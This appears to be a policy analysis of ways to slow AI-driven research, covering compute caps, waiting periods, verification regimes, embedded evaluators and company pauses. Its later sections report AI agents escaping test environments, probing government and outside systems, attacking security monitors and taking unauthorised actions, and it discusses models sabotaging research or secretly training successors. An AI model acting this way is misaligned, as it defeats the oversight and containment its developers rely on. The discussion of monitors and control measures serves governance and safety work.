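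Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains. After pretraining, a unit of compute often adds more ability when used to train a model to reason than when used for other work. Developers also use compute for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and a finished model can do more with web search or a coding environment. More importantly for an intelligence explosion, a limit on each training run does not limit the experiments that produce better algorithms.

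A limit on total chips would also restrict AI research experiments, and data centres are hard to hide. The blog Continuations proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding massive capacity, so even a coarse agreement would delay it significantly. But a limit on new data centres leaves the existing ones running, and a software-driven explosion would start there. It also takes chips away from medicine and safety research as well as capability research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* rejects data-centre moratoriums and six-month training pauses as unattractive on their own, and recommends starting with a hard cap on the compute companies use for internal research.

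### Can thought replace experiments?

A cap on research computing power will slow the discovery of better algorithms if they come mainly from large experiments, which require many chips. If AI researchers can instead predict what those experiments would show, software will keep improving quickly under the cap.

A simple production function makes the disagreement more precise. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

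software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers and *C* is research compute. Doubling the labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Halving the compute alone makes progress 27% slower, and the company could make up for that with 76% more labour. An AI company with automated researchers could easily find that much.

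This formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute, which may be wrong. A more general version lets the ease of substitution vary:

*P* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *P* is the pace of software progress, and all three quantities equal 1 today. ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is close to zero, the formula behaves like Greenblatt's. When it is negative, a fixed amount of compute sets a maximum pace, however much labour there is. If ρ is −1, unlimited AI labour can only double today's pace, and a cap that leaves a quarter of the compute would lower that maximum to half of today's pace. If ρ is −0.2, unlimited labour can raise the pace to 32 times today's, and the same cap would lower that maximum to eight times. The cap therefore prevents an explosion if ρ is −1 but only weakens one if ρ is −0.2.

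Nobody has measured ρ under these conditions. Davidson pointed out in 2023 that there are few, if any, measured cases of a field suddenly gaining a huge amount of intellectual labour while its other inputs stayed the same. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence.

AI's abilities and the computing power behind them have grown together, which is some evidence that compute matters a lot. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which new ideas come from experiments. Time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. Under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than if the past trend simply continued.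 But the model assumes that a software-driven explosion can't happen. The number of human researchers also grew during those years, so the same history could fit a model in which labour mattered more.

Tadepalli's evidence is more recent. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. Accounting for this extra compute reduces the share due to AI to less than half, which strengthens the case for restricting research compute. However, the argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of how it used its chips.

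*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute developers used to create each of 36 pretraining improvements that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Among improvements that needed significant resources, the compute requirement doubled every year, but Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow innovation much. That is a serious problem for the strictest versions of the argument that compute is a bottleneck on algorithmic progress. It is less of a problem for a cap on all research compute, because a developer also needs chips to check that an idea works at full scale and to train a model that uses it.

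Davidson considers the need to run experiments the strongest objection to very fast software progress, but not a decisive one. Some experiments fail because of bugs that more careful planning would have caught, and others run longer than necessary because nobody is watching the interim results. AI systems doing research could fix both problems, and could spend weeks analysing results that a human team would look at for an afternoon. Many improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompts and tools, don't need large experiments.

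METR's November report found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That finding supports this side, but Anthropic was free to add chips during that period, so it is only weak evidence of what would happen under a cap.

A cap can make an explosion considerably slower without preventing it, even if Davidson is right about the workarounds. A developer with plenty of chips can also plan its experiments better and stop them early. In Greenblatt's formula, cutting compute to a quarter slows progress by the same proportion however much labour the developer has.

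### AI researchers need chips too

So far, the formulas have treated labour and compute as separate, which makes sense for human researchers. But AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) notes that extra compute speeds up research by allowing both more AI researchers and more experiments.

In Davidson's example of how large this workforce could be, the chips used to train an AI capable of doing all AI research could run 40 million forward passes per second. A forward pass is a single run of a model's calculations, which for a language model produces about one token of text. Even if the AI needed a thousand passes to match one second of human thought, the chips could match 40,000 people working continuously. Leading companies had only hundreds of people working on their best models at the time. A cap on research compute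 would reduce both the number of these AI workers and the experiments they could run.

A cap on computing power slows research more as the research becomes automated. While humans do all the work, cutting compute affects only the compute term in Greenblatt's formula, which has an exponent of 0.45. If AI does all the work and the number of AI researchers is proportional to the number of chips, the cut affects both terms, and their exponents add up to 1. A quarter of the chips would then produce a quarter of the progress. The true effect is probably smaller, because a team four times as large usually does less than four times as much useful work.

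*how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a version of the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the combined effect of cutting the compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs by a factor of ten. Progress slows tenfold at first but then partly recovers. By the time the slowed developer reaches any given ability, it has had longer to improve its algorithms, so it can train more efficiently than a faster developer could at the same stage. The takeoff becomes about six times slower overall, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding, the takeoff is about five times slower.

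A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent of about 0.78, since 10^0.78 is roughly 6. The interval corresponds to exponents from 0.54 to 0.90. Gan's model of a single company, in which halving the research share slows progress by about 30% at first, implies an exponent of about 0.5. These figures depend on opinion more than they appear to. For example, the AI Futures Project polled AI researchers to estimate how much experiments contribute to software progress.

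### Dean and Larsen's proposal

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed a cap on the share of compute that AI companies use for capability research. Companies would regularly publish how they use their chips, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as AI research, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of these. They also count the part of customers' use that a company feeds back into training. They admit that a precise definition is hard, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the definition.

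In one illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute devoted to capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Research with little effect on capabilities, which includes safety research, grows from 4% to 11%, as does the share for classifiers that detect misuse. The remaining 7% is idle before and after, for example because new machines are not yet running. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, which would help pay for the slowdown.

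Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use it to set up something more durable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that without a deliberate slowdown, AIs that outperform the best human researchers will probably arrive during 2027. If so, a company would have to start the cap almost immediately to get the full benefit.

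*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier version from the AI Futures Project, sets minimum shares for other uses of compute instead of a maximum for research. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Because regulators would find it hard to tell the two kinds of research apart, companies would have to publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share. A company that secretly used that share for capabilities research would therefore be paying for work its competitors could also use.

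Publication also discourages some useful safety research, because a company won't want to experiment on its best model if that means revealing how the model works. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, allow companies to withhold details such as a model's structure, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

The customer minimum has a different loophole. A company could sell its model to another firm, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Even with such rules, spending nearly all compute on customers would not stop all progress. People could find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a company that saw the rule coming could produce the data for its next model in advance.

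### From 65% to 15%

Suppose a company uses 65% of its compute for capability research and a new law limits this to 15%. The company keeps 23% of its former research compute (15/65). If the pace of progress scales with research compute to the power of 0.45, it falls to 52% of its former level (0.23^0.45). With an exponent of 0.78, it falls to 32%. If the company added no new chips, a year's work would take 1.9 years in the first case and 3.1 years in the second.

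But companies keep buying chips. If the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute will return to its original level after about 16 months, because 0.23 × 3^1.33 is roughly 1. From then on, it will have as much research compute as it would have had 16 months earlier without the cap. The cap therefore can't delay progress by more than about 16 months, whatever the exponent. The actual delay is shorter because the company also makes some progress in the first 16 months.

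The table shows the delay when total compute triples every year and the cap stays at 15%.

| When AI of a given ability would arrive without a cap | Delay with exponent 0.45 | Delay with exponent 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| In 6 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| In 1 year | 8 months | 11 months |
| In 2 years | 11 months | 14 months |
| Much later | Almost 16 months | Almost 16 months |

These delays are close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year, which suggests that their figure does not depend on an extreme view of how much research needs compute. Growth in the chip supply matters more in the long run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this growth will probably slow, because investors are unsure of their returns and larger projects take longer. If the company's total compute only doubled every year, it would need about 25 months to regain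 its former research compute, and the maximum delay would rise accordingly.

For a longer delay, the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. If total compute triples every year, it would have to lower the cap to 5% after one year and 1.7% after two to keep research compute at 23% of its original level. AI that would otherwise arrive in a year would then take two and a half years with an exponent of 0.45, or five years with an exponent of 0.78. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would have the same effect without regular cuts. However, it would restrict the largest companies most, whereas a percentage cap lets them keep their lead in research compute.

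A tightening cap also makes failure more dangerous. If the company returned to a 65% share after a year under a constant 15% cap, its research compute would immediately rise about fourfold. After two years under the tightening cap, its research compute would rise 39-fold.

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same objection to a much larger plan. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building chips, so total compute would be about 100 times greater by 2033. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year could be over in about two weeks. Forethought calls this unused potential "dry tinder". The objection is a good reason to limit the growth of total chips as well if a strict research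 cap is to last for years, but it is weaker against a one-year cap.

### Caps compared with waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which models can do AI research but doesn't limit how much compute the research uses. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers this kind of limit on internal use to moving compute away from capability research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) also considers freezes, which stop developers from using any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research. It concludes that caps are about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better, but notes that this judgement could easily change.

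Compute caps and waiting periods work best at different times. A cap slows research immediately, even if humans are still doing most of it. A waiting period does little at first, because last month's model is nearly as useful as this month's, but it has more effect once each model is much better than the one before. The AI Futures Project found the same pattern when it modelled a nine-month lag. Compared with minimum compute shares, the lag allowed faster progress at lower levels of ability and slower progress at higher ones.

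The earlier example of a waiting period can also show how a cap and a waiting period could combine. Each new model does research twice as fast as its predecessor, so without any limits the first generation takes six months, the second three, and so on. Suppose a tightening cap keeps research at a third of its uncapped pace, and older models can keep working during the 60-day wait.

| | No limits | 60-day wait | Cap | Both |
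|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation ready | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Third generation ready | 10.5 months | 12.5 months | 31.5 months | 33.5 months |
| Sixth generation ready | 11.8 months | 15.8 months | 35.4 months | 40 months |
| Time between fifth and sixth | 6 days | 23 days | 17 days | 34 days |

The cap causes a much longer total delay, but most of the extra time comes before the third generation. Between the fifth and sixth generations, the wait alone gives people more time than the cap alone. This matters because the AI Futures Project expects both the risk of moving too fast and the value of extra time to be greatest late in an intelligence explosion, when AI can also help with safety research and government.

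Capping computing power before an intelligence explosion begins can still be useful. If a company's security is poor, keeping its models less capable for longer gives thieves less to steal. A cap that starts now also doesn't depend on anyone recognising when an explosion begins.

Waiting periods have some advantages besides the delay. They postpone a model's chance to sabotage AI research or secretly train its successor to share its own goals. If companies can release a model to the public before using it for research, outsiders may also discover its problems before that use begins. People who doubt that an explosion is coming may accept a waiting period more readily, because they expect it to have little effect.

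Leaving politics aside, Lifland and Dean would combine the cap with the waiting period or freeze, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the other measure for its longer-term benefits. They consider the two close enough in value that if one is much easier to introduce, supporters should concentrate on it. Neither works if a company has unmonitored chips, which it could use to exceed the cap or to put a new model to work early. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should begin with verified reports of how they use their compute.

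## Checking that a slowdown is being kept

A company is unlikely to slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are secretly carrying on, so an agreement needs a way to check that everyone is complying. The checks depend on which limit the companies have accepted.

| Limit | What an auditor has to establish |
|---|---|
| Limit on total chips | How many chips a company or country has, and where they are |
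| Limit on training runs | That no site, or group of linked sites, is running a larger training job than the rules allow |
| Research-compute cap | How much of the chips' work is capability research |
| Waiting period | Which models are doing AI research |
| Capability ceiling | How capable every model is, including unreleased ones |
| Required safety case | That the promised safeguards are running everywhere, and that no unapproved training has begun |

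To check a waiting period, an auditor would need more than the records of who used the new model and for what, because anyone with a copy of the model and enough chips can run it. Lifland argues that the auditor therefore has to confirm both that the known chips are doing what the company reports and that there are no others. The auditor also has to separate internal use from customers' use and watch for research that customers pass back to the company. Hidden chips would make safeguards hard to check too, because a company could switch off its monitoring on them.

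Lifland concludes, with medium confidence, that almost any proposal short of switching the chips off needs verified accounts of how companies use their computing power.

### Accounting for a developer's chips

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce such accounts, as part of their proposal for a research-compute cap. The company would first log every job in a database, along with its size in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Each entry would record the kind of work, who ran it, on which chips and when. For a research job, the company would also store the code and data, any other jobs or agents it started, and any agent that started it. If AI agents launch much of the research, an auditor without these links could face thousands of short jobs with no sign of which project they belonged to.

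AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Customer use needs a separate check to find the part that feeds back into training. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, that part is 2 of the 19 percentage points that serve customers. Adding it to the 64% that goes directly to capability research gives the 66% total.

The company also has to convert different chips into a common unit, and the ratio it uses can change the share of compute it reports as research. Suppose it uses 100,000 older chips to serve customers and 20,000 newer ones for research. If each newer chip does the work of three older ones, research takes 37.5% of the compute. If the company counts each newer chip as only two older ones, the reported share falls to 29%. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion ratios.

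Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the audited accounts perhaps every two weeks. Each report would include the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects, chosen at random from the work the company says does not improve capabilities. Suppose the work in this category takes 11% of the compute, but 3 of those 11 percentage points are really capability research. A sample of 30 projects would almost certainly include some of it. But if readers recognised only one in ten disguised projects, a single report would have a 56% chance of exposing the company.

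Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, for example by making them part of a company's financial disclosures. Directors who might be liable would have a reason to investigate their own company. Even so, executives could lie, staff could hide work from them, and people could gradually drift towards flattering classifications without meaning to deceive anyone.

### How much error a cap can tolerate

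Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to exploit the method's gaps. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. This figure is their judgement of how well the proposed system would withstand the attacks they identified, not a measurement from a working audit. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

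An error of 6% could be tolerable or serious, depending on how strict the cap is. If the error means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research, under a 15% cap, might be using 21%. That is 40% more research compute than the cap allows, enough to make progress about 16% to 30% faster, using the earlier exponents. Under a 5% cap, the same error could hide more than double the allowed research compute. If the cap tightened every year, it would soon be smaller than the error.

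### Evaluators inside the company

Accounts of chip use cannot show whether a company follows its own safety rules or describes its models honestly. In September, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators check this. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not other companies followed.

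Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

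The best evidence that outsiders add something comes from METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic, most of which took place before the embedded team started. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

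The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

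Yet METR's review also shows how much an evaluator can miss. Lorica notes that the team interviewed only about 15 employees and lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Its estimate of the acceleration fell from about 2 to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Anthropic said it made redactions to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it, so readers know what kind of evidence they are taking on trust. That may satisfy the public, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would probably want to see more.

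In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous writer Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and that it is not independent by the standards of accounting. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

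Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. The law Amodei proposed in November would address part of this by requiring embedded evaluators, but it would not give METR more staff or change who its staff are friends with. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't get them fixed before it collapsed in 2023.

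OpenAI's version gives outsiders less freedom. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for narrower assessments. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may report that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

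Better access will not help much if nobody knows how to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark might only mean that training taught the model to pass it. This is a serious problem for checking a safety case, but a smaller one for checking a compute cap or a waiting period, since an evaluator can establish that a company used a model too early without knowing how dangerous it was.

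### Checks between states

Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to accept a company's own logs or the word of evaluators it invited in. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system of checks that starts with the chips. It would prevent training runs above a set size anywhere in the world, and an expert panel would revise the limit as better algorithms made smaller runs more capable. Most of its mechanisms come from work on verifying and enforcing international AI agreements by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

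A global registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. Sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, and later checks would confirm that the chips were still where they were supposed to be. This is feasible partly because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But even a small gap in the registry could matter. If 1% of 10 million registered chips were unaccounted for, those 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, assuming each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

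Inspectors could visit the declared data centres, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and examine how the machines are connected. They could also check electricity use. If a site declared enough equipment to draw 140 megawatts but used 168, they would look for undeclared equipment drawing the other 28. Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether the chips are serving customers or doing capability research, so they would also need some access to the logs. Governments will resist this where the same machines are used for military or secret commercial work.

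Controls built into the hardware could prevent some violations instead of detecting them afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe four:

- A cap on operations makes the hardware stop after a set amount of computation.
- Offline licensing makes a chip stop working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence.
- A fixed set allows a chip to exchange data quickly only with a small group of others, so nobody can join thousands of them into one large training cluster.
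- Model locking restricts which models a chip can run.

Offline licensing is particularly useful for a halt, because chips with 30-day licences would all stop within a month if nobody renewed them. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such controls to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying the worker, and verification to a later tax audit. A state still needs verification, because a well-funded opponent who physically holds a chip may find a way to disable the control.

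Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites. Satellites can spot large buildings with unusual cooling equipment or power lines, and agencies can trace purchases, intercept messages and recruit informants. Whistleblowers may notice activity that satellites can't detect. If 200 people had to know about a secret project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87%. Automated research weakens this check. If AI agents did most of the work and only ten people had to know, the chance would fall to about 10%.

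| Tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Governments already use them to monitor weapons programmes | A reliable way to tell what the chips in a building are doing |
| Sales and export controls | Several countries restrict exports of advanced chips | Consistent rules and better checks after a sale |
| Chip registry | Manufacturers and sellers have their own records | A shared international record, including chips already sold |
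| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors can count equipment and measure electricity use | Agreed access, and a way to protect secrets |
| Compute disclosure | Companies already track much of their chip use | Common definitions, complete logs and tested audits |
| Hardware controls | Designs, and some basic security features on current chips | Tamper-resistant versions and time to replace older chips |

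Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. An agreement that began in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspection, sales records and intelligence gathering, which work best against large, conspicuous projects.

### Small experiments, ideas and undeclared sites

A large training run is hard to hide. With the same chips as before, a run of 10²⁶ operations over three months would occupy about 32,000 of them and might draw 45 megawatts, enough for nearly 40,000 American homes. A one-week experiment on 1,000 chips would use some four hundred times fewer operations and need only about 1.4 megawatts, a supply that many businesses have. Governments could extend inspections to much smaller clusters, but they would then have to check universities, hospitals and ordinary companies, most of which have nothing to do with an intelligence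 explosion.

Most of the hardware controls would not stop small experiments either. A fixed set of chips too small to train a leading model may be large enough to test a new algorithm. Compute disclosure could still catch such experiments inside a declared company, because auditors would see all its jobs, whatever their size.

Ideas are even harder to monitor, since a researcher can think of a better training method without using a chip and can take it to another company or country. An auditor might notice an undeclared idea only when someone used it. For example, if a cap was supposed to halve the pace of progress, a year's work should make algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient instead of three times. A company whose next model showed the full threefold gain would have to explain it. But with the 20% measurement errors assumed earlier, this test would be wrong about one time in six, and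 the company would already have the better algorithm by the time an auditor ran the test.

An undeclared site worries people most, because it could combine unreported chips with ideas and models from declared research. How quickly inspectors have to find it depends on its size. On the earlier exponents, a site with 5% of the research chips that a leading company had before the slowdown would need roughly four to ten years to make the progress that the company used to make in one. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding the site each year, they would have a 76% chance of finding it within four years and a 97% chance within ten.

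A site that size poses little threat to a one-year slowdown, because the declared companies would still have more chips and make faster progress, but it could eventually overtake them during a long halt. The estimate is also too optimistic if the site starts with a stolen model that can already do AI research. Its progress would then speed up as the model improved, and inspectors might have months instead of years.

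## What AI companies have promised and done alone

No one has yet signed an agreement that includes chip registries and inspections. Until someone does, companies can slow only themselves. Since 2023, several have promised to do so if their models become too dangerous, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work.

### Pause clauses and how they changed

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained at its "Critical" level of risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. In each case the company chose the threshold,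 tested its own model and decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

Anthropic rolled back its commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while the others carried on. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would still delay development as needed, but only until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. Since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the clause can delay development by a few months at most. In November, Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is his broadest promise and the hardest to hold the company to, because it depends on what Anthropic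 believes.

Promises about automated research vary widely. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a model at its Critical level for self-improvement until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs. But it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

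Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its thresholds for automated research. This could delay the model's use, but it does not commit the company to stopping research. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated research, and xAI's 2025 framework had no threshold for it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments.

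### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps, which can happen out of order. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks some of this will need government support because it is legally difficult for competitors to arrange. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

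Evaluators come first because they make it possible to check later promises, though they do not slow anything themselves. Amodei concedes that without them, Anthropic decides what the public learns. Its reports run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and give the government power to pace frontier AI development. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards complying with such a law before any is enacted.

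### OpenAI's pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. The finding that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities came on the night of 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold.

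OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, while smaller training runs continued. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some experimental runs, but it judged Astra safe enough to release and released it within days.

Before the large run resumed, OpenAI isolated AI-written code more strictly from its networks and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. The company also tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would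 attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filtering of domain-name requests, which computers use to find websites, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to agents' unexpected probing of government websites.

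This pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI closed the gap at two layers, abandoned the training run in which the model had tried to escape even though its rewards penalised this, and planned a new run with more alignment work. By 18 November, OpenAI was training its frontier models offline and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

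### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that automatically blocks attempts to escape a test.

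Amodei says no incident prompted the measures of 30 November. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It also adopted its trial 14-day wait, paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

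The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most come from the teams that make its models more capable. The new moves may last longer than the six weeks, because the first group moved indefinitely.

The table compares what each measure stopped, what continued, who could check it and how much delay it caused.

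| Measure | What stopped | What went on | Who could check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and public products | OpenAI's staff; outsiders reviewed the original incident | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | Public products | OpenAI's staff | Eleven days, and one abandoned run |
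| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Other training and public products | Anthropic's staff; METR was to review the incidents | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, pretraining | The next frontier pretraining run | Smaller-scale research | Embedded evaluators, as far as their access allows | At least six weeks for the model |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Capability research using the newest model | The same research using older models | Embedded evaluators, if they can see usage records | Two to four weeks, if kept throughout the takeoff |
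| Anthropic, releases | General release of new frontier models | Most internal use | Anyone | Little or none to research |

The public can easily check only the pause on releases, which does the least to slow the feedback loop, and mostly has to trust the companies about the rest. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a faked pause would be so flagrant that an employee would expose it. But an employee could expose a run that started early much more easily than a delay Anthropic had already planned. Evaluators would need to see the original schedule to distinguish a planned delay from a real pause.

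### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project's model suggests that postponing the pretraining run by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, Lifland reports. The delay is so much shorter than the postponement mostly because research continues in the meantime. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. They can also keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning, which Larsen and colleagues think might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

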